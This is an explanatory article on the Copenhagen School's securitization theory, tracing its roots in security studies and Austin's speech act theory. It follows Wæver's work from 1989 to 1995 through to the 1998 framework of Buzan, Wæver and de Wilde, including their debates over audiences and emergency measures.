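# Securitization as a speech act: the Copenhagen School's account of how issues become existential threats

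## Security studies and speech act theory before 1989

Securitization theory holds that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with the standing to do so presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience accepts the claim, making possible measures that ordinary rules would forbid. Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, began setting out the theory in 1989 and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book.

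The Copenhagen School's account of securitization drew on two fields that had little to do with each other. One was security studies, the branch of international relations concerned with war, defence and threats to states. The other was speech act theory, a strand of Oxford philosophy about what people do when they speak.

### Security as a condition

"Security" became the field's leading concept only after 1945. Earlier writers had studied war, grand strategy and geopolitics. As Buzan and Hansen (2009) recount in *The Evolution of International Security Studies*, the new term covered questions that "defence" had left out, such as social cohesion. For most of the Cold War, though, scholars applied it largely to nuclear weapons and the Soviet threat.

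Arnold Wolfers, a political scientist in the United States, noticed early how broadly the term "national security" could be applied. Politicians had taken to defending their policies in its name, and Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, warned that it could make almost any policy appealing. In the debates over the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route with a plainly economic purpose, supporters spoke mainly of its value for defence in wartime, while some opponents stressed its vulnerability to attack.

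Wolfers distinguished two senses of national security: objective security, the absence of threats to values a nation already holds, and subjective security, the absence of fear that somebody will attack those values. A nation can have much of one and little of the other. After the First World War, France asked for further guarantees, arguing that its position was exceptionally dangerous, but other powers in the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective assessment. Wolfers doubted that anyone could supply one in advance, because the chance of a future attack is always a matter of judgement. It is sometimes possible to tell how far a nation misjudged its danger, but only in hindsight. He also remarked that survival had rarely been at stake for the major powers, whatever campaigners for greater security efforts had told the public.

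In both senses, security is a condition that a nation can have more or less of, and neither sense covers what a government does when it calls something a matter of security.

### The widening debate of the 1980s

In the 1970s, as the nuclear relationship between the superpowers stabilized, scholars began pressing to extend the security agenda beyond military issues. In a 1983 article, the American political scientist Richard Ullman proposed redefining a threat to national security as any sequence of events that threatens to lower the quality of life of a state's inhabitants drastically and quickly, or to narrow its government's choices significantly. A severe enough epidemic meets this definition, even if no enemy caused it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (1997), a research institute in Washington, analysts often cite the article as the first to draw mainstream attention to a broader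 view of security. The institute also names Ullman as perhaps the most notable of the writers who later narrowed or took back such proposals.

The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg started from four human needs (survival, development, freedom and identity) and defined security as the combined defence of all of them. Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, called this a legitimate programme for world society but a poor concept of security. Individuals have many needs, and almost anything can hurt them, so everything becomes a potential security problem and the word loses its meaning. Wæver added that the leading theorists of security did not feel threatened by this concept.

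Buzan's *People, States and Fear* (1983) stayed closer to the mainstream. In a later article, Buzan wrote that its aim was to introduce security as an alternative to peace and power, the rival concepts around which the discipline had organised its debates. Buzan argued that understanding national security requires looking at individuals and the international system as well as the state. Buzan also asked why scholars had left so important an idea so undeveloped. Part of the answer was that vagueness is useful to governments, which can cite security to justify actions "that would otherwise have to be explained".

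The political theorist R. B. J. Walker thought this was as far as anyone could go within conventional assumptions. But Walker (1988), in *The Concept of Security and International Relations Theory*, complained that the analysis still focused too heavily on states and had little room for ecological breakdown, countries as worried about debt as about missiles, or states that had become a major danger to their own people. Walker noted that other critics asked more simply whose security was at issue.

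Two proposals were conflated in this debate. Some writers wanted to add new kinds of threat, such as pollution or migration, and others wanted to secure something besides the state. Krause and Williams (1996), in *Broadening the Agenda of Security Studies*, call the first broadening and the second deepening. Both met resistance from neorealists, who see international politics as a contest among self-interested states with no authority above them. The neorealist Stephen Walt defined the field in 1991 as the study of "the threat, use, and control of military force", and other neorealists held that a wider definition would make the field incoherent. Krause and Williams answered that the neorealist boundary itself rests on political commitments and so cannot be a neutral standard. This is a fair reply to the claim of neutrality, but it does not remove the worry about incoherence, which Wæver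 shared even though he was not a neorealist.

Wæver observed that the wideners' texts were full of phrases like "not only", "also" and "more than", and took this as evidence that the wideners had no general concept of security and had stretched one borrowed from the military case. This left open what makes a military threat a security problem, and what a currency crisis or a poisoned river would have to share with it to count as one too. Buzan had hinted at an answer by noting that military threats arrive swiftly and provoke outrage at foul play, and that defeat leaves a state exposed to the conqueror's will. Wæver found the hint suggestive but thought the literature still lacked a good account of what makes something a security problem, so he turned to the philosophy of language for one.

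### Austin on doing things with words

J. L. Austin, who held a chair of moral philosophy at Oxford, gave the lectures that became *How to Do Things with Words* at Harvard in 1955 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *John Langshaw Austin*). In that book, Austin (1962) challenged philosophers' long-held assumption that statements serve to describe facts, truly or falsely. He pointed to sentences that have the grammar of statements but perform actions. Someone who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while smashing a bottle against it is naming the ship, not reporting that it is being named. "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" and the words of a marriage ceremony work the same way. Austin called these utterances performatives and held that they are neither true nor false.

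Austin found it hard to separate performatives from statements, because stating something is also doing something. Midway through the lectures, he therefore started again and asked in how many senses saying something is doing something. One of his examples is a man who says "Shoot her!"

When a man says "Shoot her," the locutionary act is uttering those words with their meaning, where "shoot" means shoot and "her" refers to a particular woman. The illocutionary act is what he does, by convention, in saying them. He could use the same words to order, urge or advise the listener to shoot. The perlocutionary effect is what he brings about by saying them, such as persuading the listener to fire. If the listener ignores his order, he has still performed the illocutionary act of ordering.

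Austin offered a rough test for distinguishing illocutionary acts from perlocutionary ones. A speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that", but cannot alarm someone by saying "I alarm you that", because alarm is an effect on the hearer that no convention guarantees. Austin thought that, for the same reason, a judge who heard the words should be able to decide which illocutionary act the speaker had performed, but not which perlocutionary act.

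The test makes the separation look cleaner than it is, because an illocutionary act also needs an effect of a kind. Austin called this effect uptake, meaning that the hearers understand both the words and the force with which the speaker uses them. A speaker has not warned a crowd that heard nothing. But uptake requires only understanding, so a person can understand a warning and still think it foolish. A bet requires more, because someone must accept it. Much of the later argument about securitization is about whether declaring a threat to survival is more like giving a warning or making a bet.

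### How a speech act fails

If performatives are not true or false, they must go wrong in some other way. Austin called these failures infelicities. His six rules for avoiding them are now usually called felicity conditions. Austin marked the last two with a Greek gamma, but Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, uses the letter C, which is easier to follow. The examples in the table are Austin's.

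| Condition | What it requires | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | There is an accepted conventional procedure with a conventional effect, in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances | A husband says "I divorce you" to his wife in a country that accepts no such way of divorcing |
| A2 | The particular people and circumstances are right for the procedure | Someone with no power to appoint says "I appoint you", or says it to a horse |
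| B1 | All participants carry out the procedure correctly | A speaker refers to "my house" but owns two |
| B2 | All participants carry it out completely | Someone offers a bet and nobody takes it |
| C1 | The participants have the thoughts, feelings or intentions that the procedure calls for | Someone promises with no intention of keeping the promise |
| C2 | The participants afterwards behave accordingly | Someone bids a guest welcome and then treats the guest churlishly |

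A breach of any A or B condition is a misfire, and the act does not take place. Austin imagines walking up to a new ship, smashing the bottle on it and proclaiming "I name this ship the *Mr. Stalin*" without being the person appointed to do so. The ship has not been named. A breach of C1 or C2 is an abuse: the act takes place, but it is hollow. The standard case is an insincere promise, which still binds the speaker. Austin insisted on this because treating promising as an inward, spiritual event gives every cheat an excuse. Applied to political speech, this means that whether officials believe in the danger they declare does not settle whether the declaration counts.

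Austin's conditions also concern the speaker's authority. A ship's captain who says "Go and pick up wood" gives an order, but on a desert island a companion can answer "I don't take orders from you", and it is then unclear whether there has been an order at all. Austin also recognized that conventions can change. People may reject a procedure they once accepted, and somebody may start a new one and get away with it, like the footballer who first picked up the ball and ran. The Copenhagen School later drew up its own, looser list of facilitating conditions, which make success more likely but do not guarantee it.

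Austin died in 1960, and the American philosopher John Searle, a former student at Oxford, gave the theory a more systematic form. In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle separated rules that regulate something people could do anyway, such as table manners, from rules that create an activity, such as those of chess. Rules that create an activity typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C", where X is an event, Y is the status it acquires, and C is the setting in which it does so. For example, saying the words and breaking the bottle (X) counts as naming the ship (Y) only when the appointed person does it at the launch (C). The new status brings rights and duties, and this part of the theory matters most to those who read securitization as an illocutionary act. Vuori treats Searle and the Italian philosopher Marina Sbisà as the two main interpreters of Austin. Sbisà (2007), in *How to read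 Austin*, likewise gives the conventional character of the effects a major role in illocution.

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida challenged Austin's exclusion of words spoken by an actor on stage or placed in a poem, uses that Austin called "parasitic" on normal speech. Derrida (1971), in *Signature, Event, Context*, argued that any sign works only because people can repeat it and recognise it away from its first speaker and setting, a property he named iterability. The formula for launching a ship succeeds because it follows a repeatable model, so it is already a sort of quotation, and the actor's version relies on the same feature that makes the real ceremony possible. Austin had granted that every conventional act can fail, and Derrida argued that a risk that is always present must be part of the act's structure rather than an external accident. It follows that no one can ever specify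 the context of an utterance completely, and that the speaker's intention, though it still matters, cannot govern everything the words do. Derrida did not deny that such acts succeed. Searle replied in the journal *Glyph* in 1977, and later declined to have the essay included in the book that collected Derrida's side of the dispute. He argued that Austin had only postponed the stage and the poem as a matter of method, and Austin's wording supports this, since the lectures exclude these cases "at present". Derrida's point about repetition holds even if Searle is right about Austin's method, and it suggests how a familiar formula might work in a setting for which nobody designed it.

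### The Copenhagen School

The central figures of the Copenhagen School are Wæver, Buzan and the Dutch international relations scholar de Wilde. Others named the group after the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, where many of its members worked. Peace research had begun as a revolt against the realist preoccupation with power, but Buzan came from traditional strategic studies and Wæver wanted to work from inside the classical discussion of national security. Lene Hansen was also at the institute. Buzan and Hansen both date their connection with the School to 1991, and describe Buzan as one of its founding figures and Hansen as a critic who tested its boundaries.

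## 1989–1995: Wæver's first account of security as a speech act

Wæver developed the theory in the late 1980s, while working on a project about the non-military side of European security. In *Københavnerskolen*, Wæver (2022) recalls that the parliamentary majority that had set up the Copenhagen institute expected material it could use in current political disputes and got something quite different. He had noticed that Eastern Bloc governments used a very broad concept of security because it let them control cultural, political and economic contacts. He had also noticed that peace researchers and environmentalists wanted a broader concept, for quite different reasons, but did not ask whether it was a good idea to treat their issues as security matters.

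In a 2022 University of Helsinki interview, *With the theory of securitisation, it is possible to investigate security threats*, Wæver recalls presenting the idea at a doctoral seminar in 1989, where every professor told him it would not work. His working paper, "Security, the Speech Act", stayed obscure until the editors of an American anthology asked contributors for their wildest ideas. His chapter in that book, "Securitization and Desecuritization" (1995), adapted parts of the paper and gave the theory its first wide readership.

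### From national security to the logic of war

Wæver begins by rejecting two assumptions that he thinks traditional strategists and their critics share: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better.

Wæver argues that "security" in the term "national security" names a field of practice in which states threaten one another, challenge one another's sovereignty and defend their independence. The word acquired this meaning over a long history of dealings between states, especially since 1945, and the people who work in the field share codes and rules about what they are doing. This meaning has little in common with the everyday one, in which being secure means being safe, so national security is not simply the safety of a state. On this view, a writer who starts from the safety of individuals and builds up to "global security" is writing about a different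 subject.

In the working paper, Wæver argues in more detail against spreading security across individual, national and international levels. According to Oleg Gaidaev's Russian-language history of the theory's origins, *Теория секьюритизации, или Хорошо забытое старое* (2021), Wæver objected that nobody can say whether "international security" means the sum of all states' security, the sum of all people's, or the stability of the international order. He also objected that security has different dynamics at each level, so a concept covering all of them would label unrelated things. In the 1995 chapter, he draws an hourglass with the state at its narrow waist to show that what happens to individuals and in the international system affects security only through the state.

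Wæver is thus conservative about whose security is at stake, but he accepts that a threat can arise in any sector, economic or environmental as well as military, if it could undercut sovereignty and so prevent the political "we" from dealing with anything else. A security problem, in his phrase, can "alter the premises for all other questions". For example, a state that has lost its independence can no longer decide its own pension policy.

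Wæver models this on war as the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz analysed it. Going to war is a political decision made for a political purpose. Once at war, though, each side has to aim at victory and follow what Wæver calls the grammar of war, because a side that keeps following the rules of politics will fight less well and lose its political purpose too. Each side's effort forces the other to match it, which pushes both towards the extreme, although circumstances moderate this in practice. The war ends in victory or defeat, and it tests whether the state can still make others acknowledge it as sovereign.

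Wæver then observes that this structure does not depend on weapons. Military force became the last resort of states because it was usually the strongest means available, a technical fact that could change. If economic or political pressure could overturn a state's order just as thoroughly, it could lead to the same sequence of challenge, resistance, escalation and recognition or defeat. Wæver learned this reading of Clausewitz from the peace researcher Anders Boserup, who had argued that nuclear weapons made war in Clausewitz's sense impossible. Wæver replied that the ultimate test could move to another sphere and the game would continue.

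This gives the wideners the general concept that Wæver thought they lacked. A currency crisis is a security problem in the same sense as an invasion if it also determines whether the state survives as a sovereign unit. The drawback is that his concept assumes an adversary and a struggle for survival.

### Saying "security"

Some developments really do destroy states, but somebody has to decide which developments fit this definition, and Wæver holds that in practice the state and its elites do. When they name something a security problem, they claim a special right to deal with it. He quotes Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who argued that a sovereign charged with keeping the peace also has the right to judge what threatens it and to do whatever seems necessary. Anyone pressing for fundamental change therefore faces an opponent who can change the rules at any moment.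 Wæver concludes that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". He accepts that rulers can easily abuse this power and does not think anyone can prevent it.

Wæver draws on Austin to argue that saying "security" is itself an act, which he classes as illocutionary. An official who says it moves a development into a special area and claims the right to use any means necessary to block it. If the declaration settles the matter, the official is not reporting a fact that an expert could check. Gaidaev reports that in the working paper Wæver analysed the act as partly informing people of a threat, partly warning them, and partly promising to use every available means against it. Wæver left perlocutionary effects aside because he did not intend the theory to cover what the declaration eventually leads to. Gaidaev explains that a declaration of security can alter a political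 situation before it has any further consequences, just as a bet changes the relationship between two people before either knows who will win.

Wæver preferred Austin to Searle. He thought Austin's original speech act theory was more playful and easier to combine with Derrida. In 2014 he complained that Searle had once again separated language from action by reducing the illocutionary act to communication.

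A government that calls something a security problem still needs the means to stop it. Wæver says that against a foreign army it needs military strength, and that against unrest it needs a repressive apparatus, a core group united enough to mobilise it, and enough legitimacy to use it without enlarging the opposition. A government that lacks these means has reason not to call something a security problem. Finland, which bordered the Soviet Union, was careful not to use the term for an inconvenience it could do nothing about.

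Keeping quiet can be prudent because invoking security can weaken a government. Even when the move works, the government usually loses some prestige by admitting that it needed such an exceptional measure. When the move fails, people start to doubt the regime itself. Wæver compares this to raising a bet, since the government stakes its general authority for a chance to control a particular issue. Suppose that workers strike over the price of food and the government calls the strike an attack on the socialist order. The government may now use force that it could not have justified in a wage dispute. But if it has to give in, it has lost on the socialist order as well as on food prices.

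In the 1989 paper, Wæver drew on Derrida's argument about failure to claim that invoking security depends on the possibility of losing. Officials can invoke security only because the word calls up an image of what would happen if the defence failed. Without that risk, there would be no reason to grant anyone special rights.

### "Less security, more politics"

Wæver defines insecurity as a situation with a security problem and no response to it, and security as one with a security problem and some measure against it. This differs from the usual view of the two as opposites, in which less of one means more of the other. Two hostile states with good defences are secure in Wæver's sense, but they still live with the threat. If there were no security problem, nobody would call the situation secure, because the question would not come up. Gaidaev quotes a remark from the working paper that people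 will, happily, never go around saying how wonderfully secure they are.

It follows that a society cannot escape a security problem by acquiring more security. It has to stop treating the matter as a question of survival and handle it by ordinary means, as economics, culture or politics. Wæver's slogan for this was "less security, more politics". His idea of politics owes much to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who understood politics as people speaking and acting together in public. In 2014 he wrote that the theory took its political vision from Arendt and its technical execution from speech act theory. In the 1989 paper he was optimistic about what would happen if politics had more room, since he thought any society had plenty of wonderful people ready to carry on the work.

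Wæver wanted to leave the concept of security as it is and apply it to fewer things, not to expose elites. Critics often say that elites present their own interests, such as class interests, as national security. Wæver thinks this presupposes a genuine security, which an analyst could find by looking at what the people objectively need, and he says that every attempt to define such needs has failed. He also thinks the special right of threatened elites will remain part of how states organise themselves. He called his position "post-structural realism". Gaidaev says Wæver took a concept from the realists and patiently questioned it until they could no longer use it comfortably.

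Desecuritization means moving an issue out of the emergency mode. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, says that Wæver coined the term together with "securitization" in the 1995 chapter, although Gaidaev finds both words in the 1989 manuscript. A minister can securitize an issue by declaring it a threat, but cannot desecuritize it simply by declaring that it is no longer one, because, as Hansen points out, that sentence still uses the language of security. People have to stop using that language for the issue altogether, which they do mainly by starting to talk about it in other terms. Hansen traces the idea to Wæver's analysis of détente, the relaxation of tension between East and West from the 1960s on.

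### Détente and the collapse of 1989

During the Cold War, almost nothing could change in Europe without the consent of those in power. Nuclear weapons ruled out change by war. Revolution was hardly more likely, because the communist governments could put down unrest, as a last resort "with the help of friends with tanks", in Wæver's words.

Governments in Western Europe had firm support at home, so they worried about Soviet missiles and diplomacy, and their concept of security became narrowly military. Governments in Eastern Europe feared their own societies and saw danger in almost any contact between their citizens and the West, so their concept of security grew to include economic matters and many kinds of interference in domestic affairs.

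Reformers in the East therefore risked giving the regime a pretext to treat any challenge serious enough to matter as a threat to its survival and crush it. Wæver thought they could either keep their challenges below the level that would set off such a response or try to negotiate that level upwards. The German peace researcher Egbert Jahn described the task as turning threats into challenges, which a government could meet with ordinary politics.

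West German policy did this indirectly. Willy Brandt, the chancellor most associated with the opening to the East, spoke of stabilising the status quo to overcome it. By removing some of the threats to the Eastern regimes, Western governments also removed some of those regimes' excuses for repression. The two sides could then argue about the excuses that remained. Much of the bargaining over human rights, and over the part of the 1975 Helsinki Accords that dealt with contacts between people, concerned the line between normal exchange and intervention. In effect, diplomats were negotiating over when an Eastern government was entitled to use extraordinary measures against contact with the West. Wæver calls this "negotiated desecuritization". Hansen later classed it as change through stabilisation, a form of desecuritization in which people stop treating one issue as a security matter while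 the larger conflict remains.

Wæver thinks that détente softened the regimes and so made another kind of change possible, though he does not claim that it brought them down. When they fell in 1989, many observers were struck that they had collapsed from the centre, without first gradually losing ground to forces outside it. Economic failure alone could not explain this. The economies had performed badly during the 1980s, but the regimes had lacked legitimacy for much longer and had survived. The new element was that they lost support within their own elites.

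To explain why this mattered, Wæver describes how the system had survived earlier crises. The party sacrificed the old leader, and a new one called for the restoration of order. The elite didn't need to ask whether the new leader's words were true, because they counted as true when spoken from the right position. By accepting them, the elite became loyal again and could impose its will on the majority. Each time, somebody found a new explanation for what had gone wrong, but this became harder as the economic failures continued. In the final crisis, no one wanted to call for order or take the position from which the call had to come.

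Wæver calls this a speech act failure. Early in 1989 he had written that the most interesting thing about a speech act is that it might fail, but he later admitted he had not drawn the obvious conclusion. He says the collapse should not have surprised a speech act analyst of European security, "although it did". For some time afterwards, politicians in both East and West found it extremely difficult to justify anything by appealing to security.

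Wæver arrived at this attractive explanation with hindsight, and it has rivals. He mentions in a note that members of the old elite were turning their political power into capitalist wealth, so they had less reason to resist change than one would expect. On that account, they kept silent because they had something to gain, whether or not they had stopped believing. He also says little about Moscow, although the Soviet leadership's unwillingness to send tanks in 1989 removed one of the means that, by his own account, a security declaration needs.

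The phrase "speech act failure" poses a further difficulty. Wæver says both that the security act "suddenly failed to work" and that nobody was willing to perform it, but these are different events. In Austin's scheme a misfire requires an attempt, so a launch at which no one steps forward to name the ship is not a misfire. The best way to defend the phrase is to apply it to the procedure as a whole. Austin allowed that people can reject a procedure they once accepted. On this reading, the Eastern elites no longer believed that a call to order from the centre would count as one, which would explain why nobody tried to issue it.

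### Against environmental security

Détente was a case of getting issues out of security, but in the same years others were trying to bring the environment into it. After 1989, strategists needed new problems to replace the Soviet threat, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies devoted an issue of its journal to non-military ones, including migration, drugs and the environment. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, called environmental problems threats to "the security of our citizens". Those who favoured the security label reasoned that governments act quickly and spend heavily on national security, and that environmental damage might call for the same response.

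Wæver thinks it is a mistake to treat environmental problems as security issues, and he draws his argument largely from other writers. Buzan had observed that environmental threats are generally unintentional. Security has traditionally been about one actor trying to impose its will on another, which a warming climate does not do. Wæver says this makes the threat no less serious, and he uses the point mainly to explain why the step from military to environmental security is larger than it looks.

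His second argument, from Richard Moss, is that when people think of security, they expect the state to defend them. A powerful central organisation is appropriate against an invading army, but Moss considered it inefficient for most environmental problems, especially global ones, and warned that it might even lead to a military approach. Daniel Deudney added that national feeling has deep links with war and with thinking in terms of "us" and "them". People who look for environmental threats abroad are likely to overlook the damage they do themselves. Finally, security is a defensive concept that protects whatever currently exists, whether or not it deserves protection.

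These arguments are not equally strong. The argument about hostile intent is strong only if war is the model for security, which most advocates of the wider agenda did not accept. The argument about remedies is empirical, so its strength will vary from one environmental problem to another, but it is the most useful because it directs attention to what a government will do once it has adopted the label. Buzan preferred to treat the environment as part of the economic agenda. He thought that making producers, consumers and tax authorities count environmental costs might achieve more in the long run than giving the state emergency powers by analogy with war. Deudney hoped that ecological awareness could mobilise people through its own values.

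Wæver has since become less sure. In the University of Helsinki interview, he still says that environmental issues should ideally be handled as environmental issues, but he calls climate change perhaps the most challenging case for the theory because the chances of dealing with it outside security may be running out. Securitizing the climate might offer a "dark hope".

### Societal security

The other new topic of the early 1990s was identity. Wæver and his colleagues distinguished state security, which has sovereignty as its criterion, from societal security, which has identity. Both concern survival, because a state without sovereignty is no longer a state, and a society that loses its identity fears that it can no longer live as itself.

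This loosens his opening claim that the concept of security refers to the state. He justified the change by arguing that European integration was altering the political units themselves. A nation that felt threatened by immigration or foreign influence could once call on its state for protection. As border controls and economic policy moved to the European level, it would have to defend itself in some other way, and Wæver expected it to do so through culture. He read a run of television programmes and seminars in Denmark on "Danishness" as a sign that Danes were coming to accept integration and were working out how to remain a nation inside the European Union with a less powerful state.

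Wæver knew the idea of societal security was dangerous. Someone who merely widens the concept of security to include identity ends up arguing over whether immigrants are a threat. Neo-Nazis can then say they are only defending their societal security, and their opponents are left telling frightened people that they have nothing to fear. The speech act approach was meant to avoid this. An analyst can study how a society comes to present itself as threatened, and with what effects, without agreeing that it is. The analyst can also look for ways to address the same concerns without using the language of security.

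A state has official representatives, but a society has none, so anyone can claim to speak for it. In Wæver's words, society "is only there to be spoken for". He concluded that nobody can predict which speakers will have legitimacy, and that analysts can only see afterwards how much they had. Neo-Nazis in Germany had at times enjoyed some public backing, while the left-wing terrorists who acted in the name of the people had received hardly any. Very occasionally an unelected body does seem to represent everyone, as Civic Forum briefly did during the Czechoslovak revolution of 1989.

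The French scholar Didier Bigo criticised the School early on for treating society and state as separate, which he attributed to a Germanic idea of the nation. Wæver conceded in 2022 that Bigo had a point, but maintained that communities can be real without being states or trying to become them. He and Buzan had been thinking of cases such as Yugoslavia and the Kurds in Turkey, where the state was one side in the conflict and so could not also arbitrate it.

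### When securitizing may be necessary

After arguing at length for less security, Wæver ends the 1995 chapter by looking at how politicians were using the word "security" in Europe after the Cold War. President George H. W. Bush had named instability as the new enemy, which was a reason to keep NATO and change as little as possible. In the European Community, the danger was fragmentation and the remedy was integration. In December 1989 the French president, François Mitterrand, said that Europe had to integrate if it was to avoid "the Europe of War". Wæver saw this as a call to defend a political order that did not yet exist, and he recognised it as securitization.

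Wæver argues that, with fighting in Yugoslavia and the possible return of rivalry between the European powers, someone who shared his general outlook might reasonably support the securitization of "Europe". Post-structuralists, among whom he partly counted himself, liked to think of their work as opening things up. He replies that politics always closes off some options, and asks what they were making room for: "Neo-nazis? War?" He adds in a note that he knowingly included his own writing among his examples of this kind of argument. In his view, whether such a move is good depends on its effects, which depend on what other people do, so nobody who makes it can be certain of being on the right side. He therefore treats desecuritization as a preference that allows exceptions, but the chapter gives no test for recognising them.

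The theory also has a more basic gap. By Wæver's definition, elites make something a security problem by declaring it one, but in his account of 1989 the outcome depends on whether others go along. A leader could restore order only if the rest of the elite rallied, and once they would not, the central position carried no power. Similarly, in his discussion of societal security, a self-appointed defender of the nation matters only with some backing. Wæver also compares the speech act to a bet to show what the speaker risks, but he says nothing about the taker, although Austin had noted that a bet requires one.

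Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, finds that these early texts emphasise the force of the utterance itself, and asks how to reconcile the audience's power with a decision that the speaker alone seems to make. Part of the answer may lie in Wæver's repeated use of the verb "claim", as when he writes that the state's representative "claims" a special right. A speaker can make a claim alone but needs other people to honour it. In 1995 Wæver did not distinguish making a claim from having it honoured. He, Buzan and de Wilde did so in 1998, when they reserved "securitization" for a claim that the relevant audience has accepted.

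## 1998: the full framework and its conditions for success

*Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) gave the theory its standard form. It began as an attempt to update Buzan's theory of regional security complexes, groups of states whose security problems are so closely linked that it makes little sense to analyse them separately. That theory dealt mostly with military and political matters, although Buzan was also arguing for a wider concept of security. In trying to remove this contradiction, the three found that they first had to deal with the complaint that a wider agenda makes the field incoherent. Wæver supplied the idea of securitization and was the main drafter of the chapter that defines the concepts. De Wilde, the newest member of the group, drafted the chapter on the environment and, according to the preface, restrained the other two from accepting realist assumptions too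 readily.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde answered the complaint as Wæver had in 1995, by keeping security tied to survival and dropping the traditional list of threats. A particular type of politics holds the field together, and an analyst can recognise it whether the subject is tanks or fisheries.

### From politics to security

On this account, every public issue falls on a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. A non-politicized issue is one that the state leaves alone and nobody debates in public. A politicized issue is part of public policy and requires government decisions and spending. A securitized issue is one that somebody has successfully presented as an existential threat. Securitization, in the book's words, "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

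An issue can move in either direction on the scale, and its place depends on how people treat it, not on how much harm it does. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory for legal scholars, compares road accidents with terrorism. Road accidents kill many more people each year, but societies accept them as a fact of life. Since September 2001, governments have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war. Road safety belongs in the middle, since governments legislate about speed limits and seat belts without anyone claiming that road accidents threaten the nation's survival.

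Buzan and colleagues call securitization both a more extreme version of politicization and its opposite. Both descriptions are defensible. Each step up the scale brings an issue more attention, and in that sense securitization goes further than politicization. But politicizing an issue means treating it as a matter of choice, for which somebody has to answer, while securitizing it means saying that it is too urgent for the usual political bargaining.

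### Actors, objects and sectors

The securitizing actor is whoever declares that something faces an existential threat, and the referent object is the thing that the actor says must survive. They are usually different, as when a prime minister says that the nation must be saved. A referent object also needs "a legitimate claim to survival". A company on the edge of bankruptcy may be about to disappear, but people in a market economy expect companies to come and go, so its directors will seldom succeed in presenting its bankruptcy as a security problem.

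The book sorts referent objects into five sectors. In the military sector, the referent object is usually the state. In the political sector, it may be sovereignty, a form of government or an official ideology. The economic sector covers national economies and sometimes a single industry, and the societal sector covers collective identities such as nations and religious communities. In the environmental sector, the object can be anything from the planet's climate to one local species. Disputes often cross these sectors. A government that restricts immigration, for example, may speak of jobs, national identity and public order in the same speech. Stritzel reports that many scholars think securitization usually does not fit such fixed categories.

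The framework also includes functional actors, who strongly influence security decisions in a sector without being the referent object or speaking on its behalf. Examples include armies and arms manufacturers in the military sector and polluting industries in the environmental sector. The chapters on the societal and political sectors do not use the term. In *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, the security scholar Rita Floyd asks what the category is for. Buzan told her in a 2018 email that the term had been "pulled out of the air" while the three were writing.

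Floyd finds that most of the book's examples of functional actors already have another role. The polluter is the source of the threat, the army carries out the emergency measures, and the arms manufacturer asks the government to securitize. The remaining function is that of the "veto" actors in the environmental chapter, who contest or ignore attempts at securitization. Floyd proposes reserving the term for people who support or oppose a securitization on behalf of others, such as a scholar who objects to the treatment of refugees. This gives the category a use, but it also implies a much smaller audience than Buzan and colleagues had in mind. Floyd reasons that if a security declaration is partly a warning and partly a promise, as Wæver held in 1989, it addresses only those it warns off and those it promises to protect.

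Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde say little about the audience, even though in their framework a securitizing move succeeds only if the audience accepts it. They do not list the audience alongside the other roles or discuss it in the chapters on the sectors.

### How much has to happen

A speaker who presents something as an existential threat has made a securitizing move, but the issue counts as securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Wæver had not drawn this distinction in 1995.

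Acceptance does not have to be free or enthusiastic. Buzan and colleagues say that any order rests on coercion as well as consent. But they add that nobody can securitize an issue by imposition alone, so even a powerful speaker has to argue the case to somebody. In 2003 Wæver described the audience as the people the speaker has to convince. For national security in a democracy, this audience is ideally the citizens, but it varies with the political system and the issue.

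The book is less clear about what has to follow acceptance. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, collects the conflicting passages. On page 25, the three write that they "do not push the demand so high" as to require that anyone adopt an emergency measure. Someone has to argue that there is an existential threat, and the argument has to gain enough resonance that such measures would be legitimate. On page 26, however, a successful securitization has three components: an existential threat, emergency action, and effects on relations between units (such as states) from breaking free of rules. They add on the same page that the securitizing actor can obtain permission to override rules and "typically" will. On page 31, they write that the audience decides whether securitization has succeeded.

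Floyd reconciles these passages by separating three stages: the speech alone is a securitizing move, the audience's acceptance creates a securitization, and the use of extraordinary measures makes it successful. But page 31 makes acceptance the test of success as well, so it seems better to take page 25 as the definition and the three components on page 26 as a description of a typical full case. On this reading, an issue is securitized when the relevant audience has accepted that it is an existential threat, to the point where measures outside the ordinary rules would be legitimate, even if nobody has taken them. On page 27, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde again name only two essentials, the designation of an existential threat that requires emergency action and a significant audience's acceptance of that designation. E-IR, a website for students of international relations, teaches much the same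 version, in which the audience has to agree on the threat and support extraordinary measures.

This reading also fits the theory's origins in speech act philosophy. Permission to break a rule changes a government's relation to its citizens, even if the government never uses it. But unused permission is hard to observe. Mark Salter, another scholar of securitization, complained that if security only *legitimizes* emergency measures, the theory doesn't clearly define failure. He proposed looking for new executive powers.

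Others have doubted that security policy normally involves exceptional measures. Floyd lists studies of migration, climate change, border control and HIV/AIDS in which scholars found security policy without them. The difficulty comes partly from an idea of the exception that Floyd traces to the German jurist Carl Schmitt, in which a ruler alone decides that there is an emergency and what to do about it. Democracies seldom work like that. Floyd suggests that in a democracy, a measure is exceptional if it requires a new law or new emergency powers, or if the state uses its existing security apparatus or emergency legislation to deal with a new kind of problem. By this definition, a parliament that passes a counter-terrorism act takes an exceptional measure, even though it follows its own procedures.

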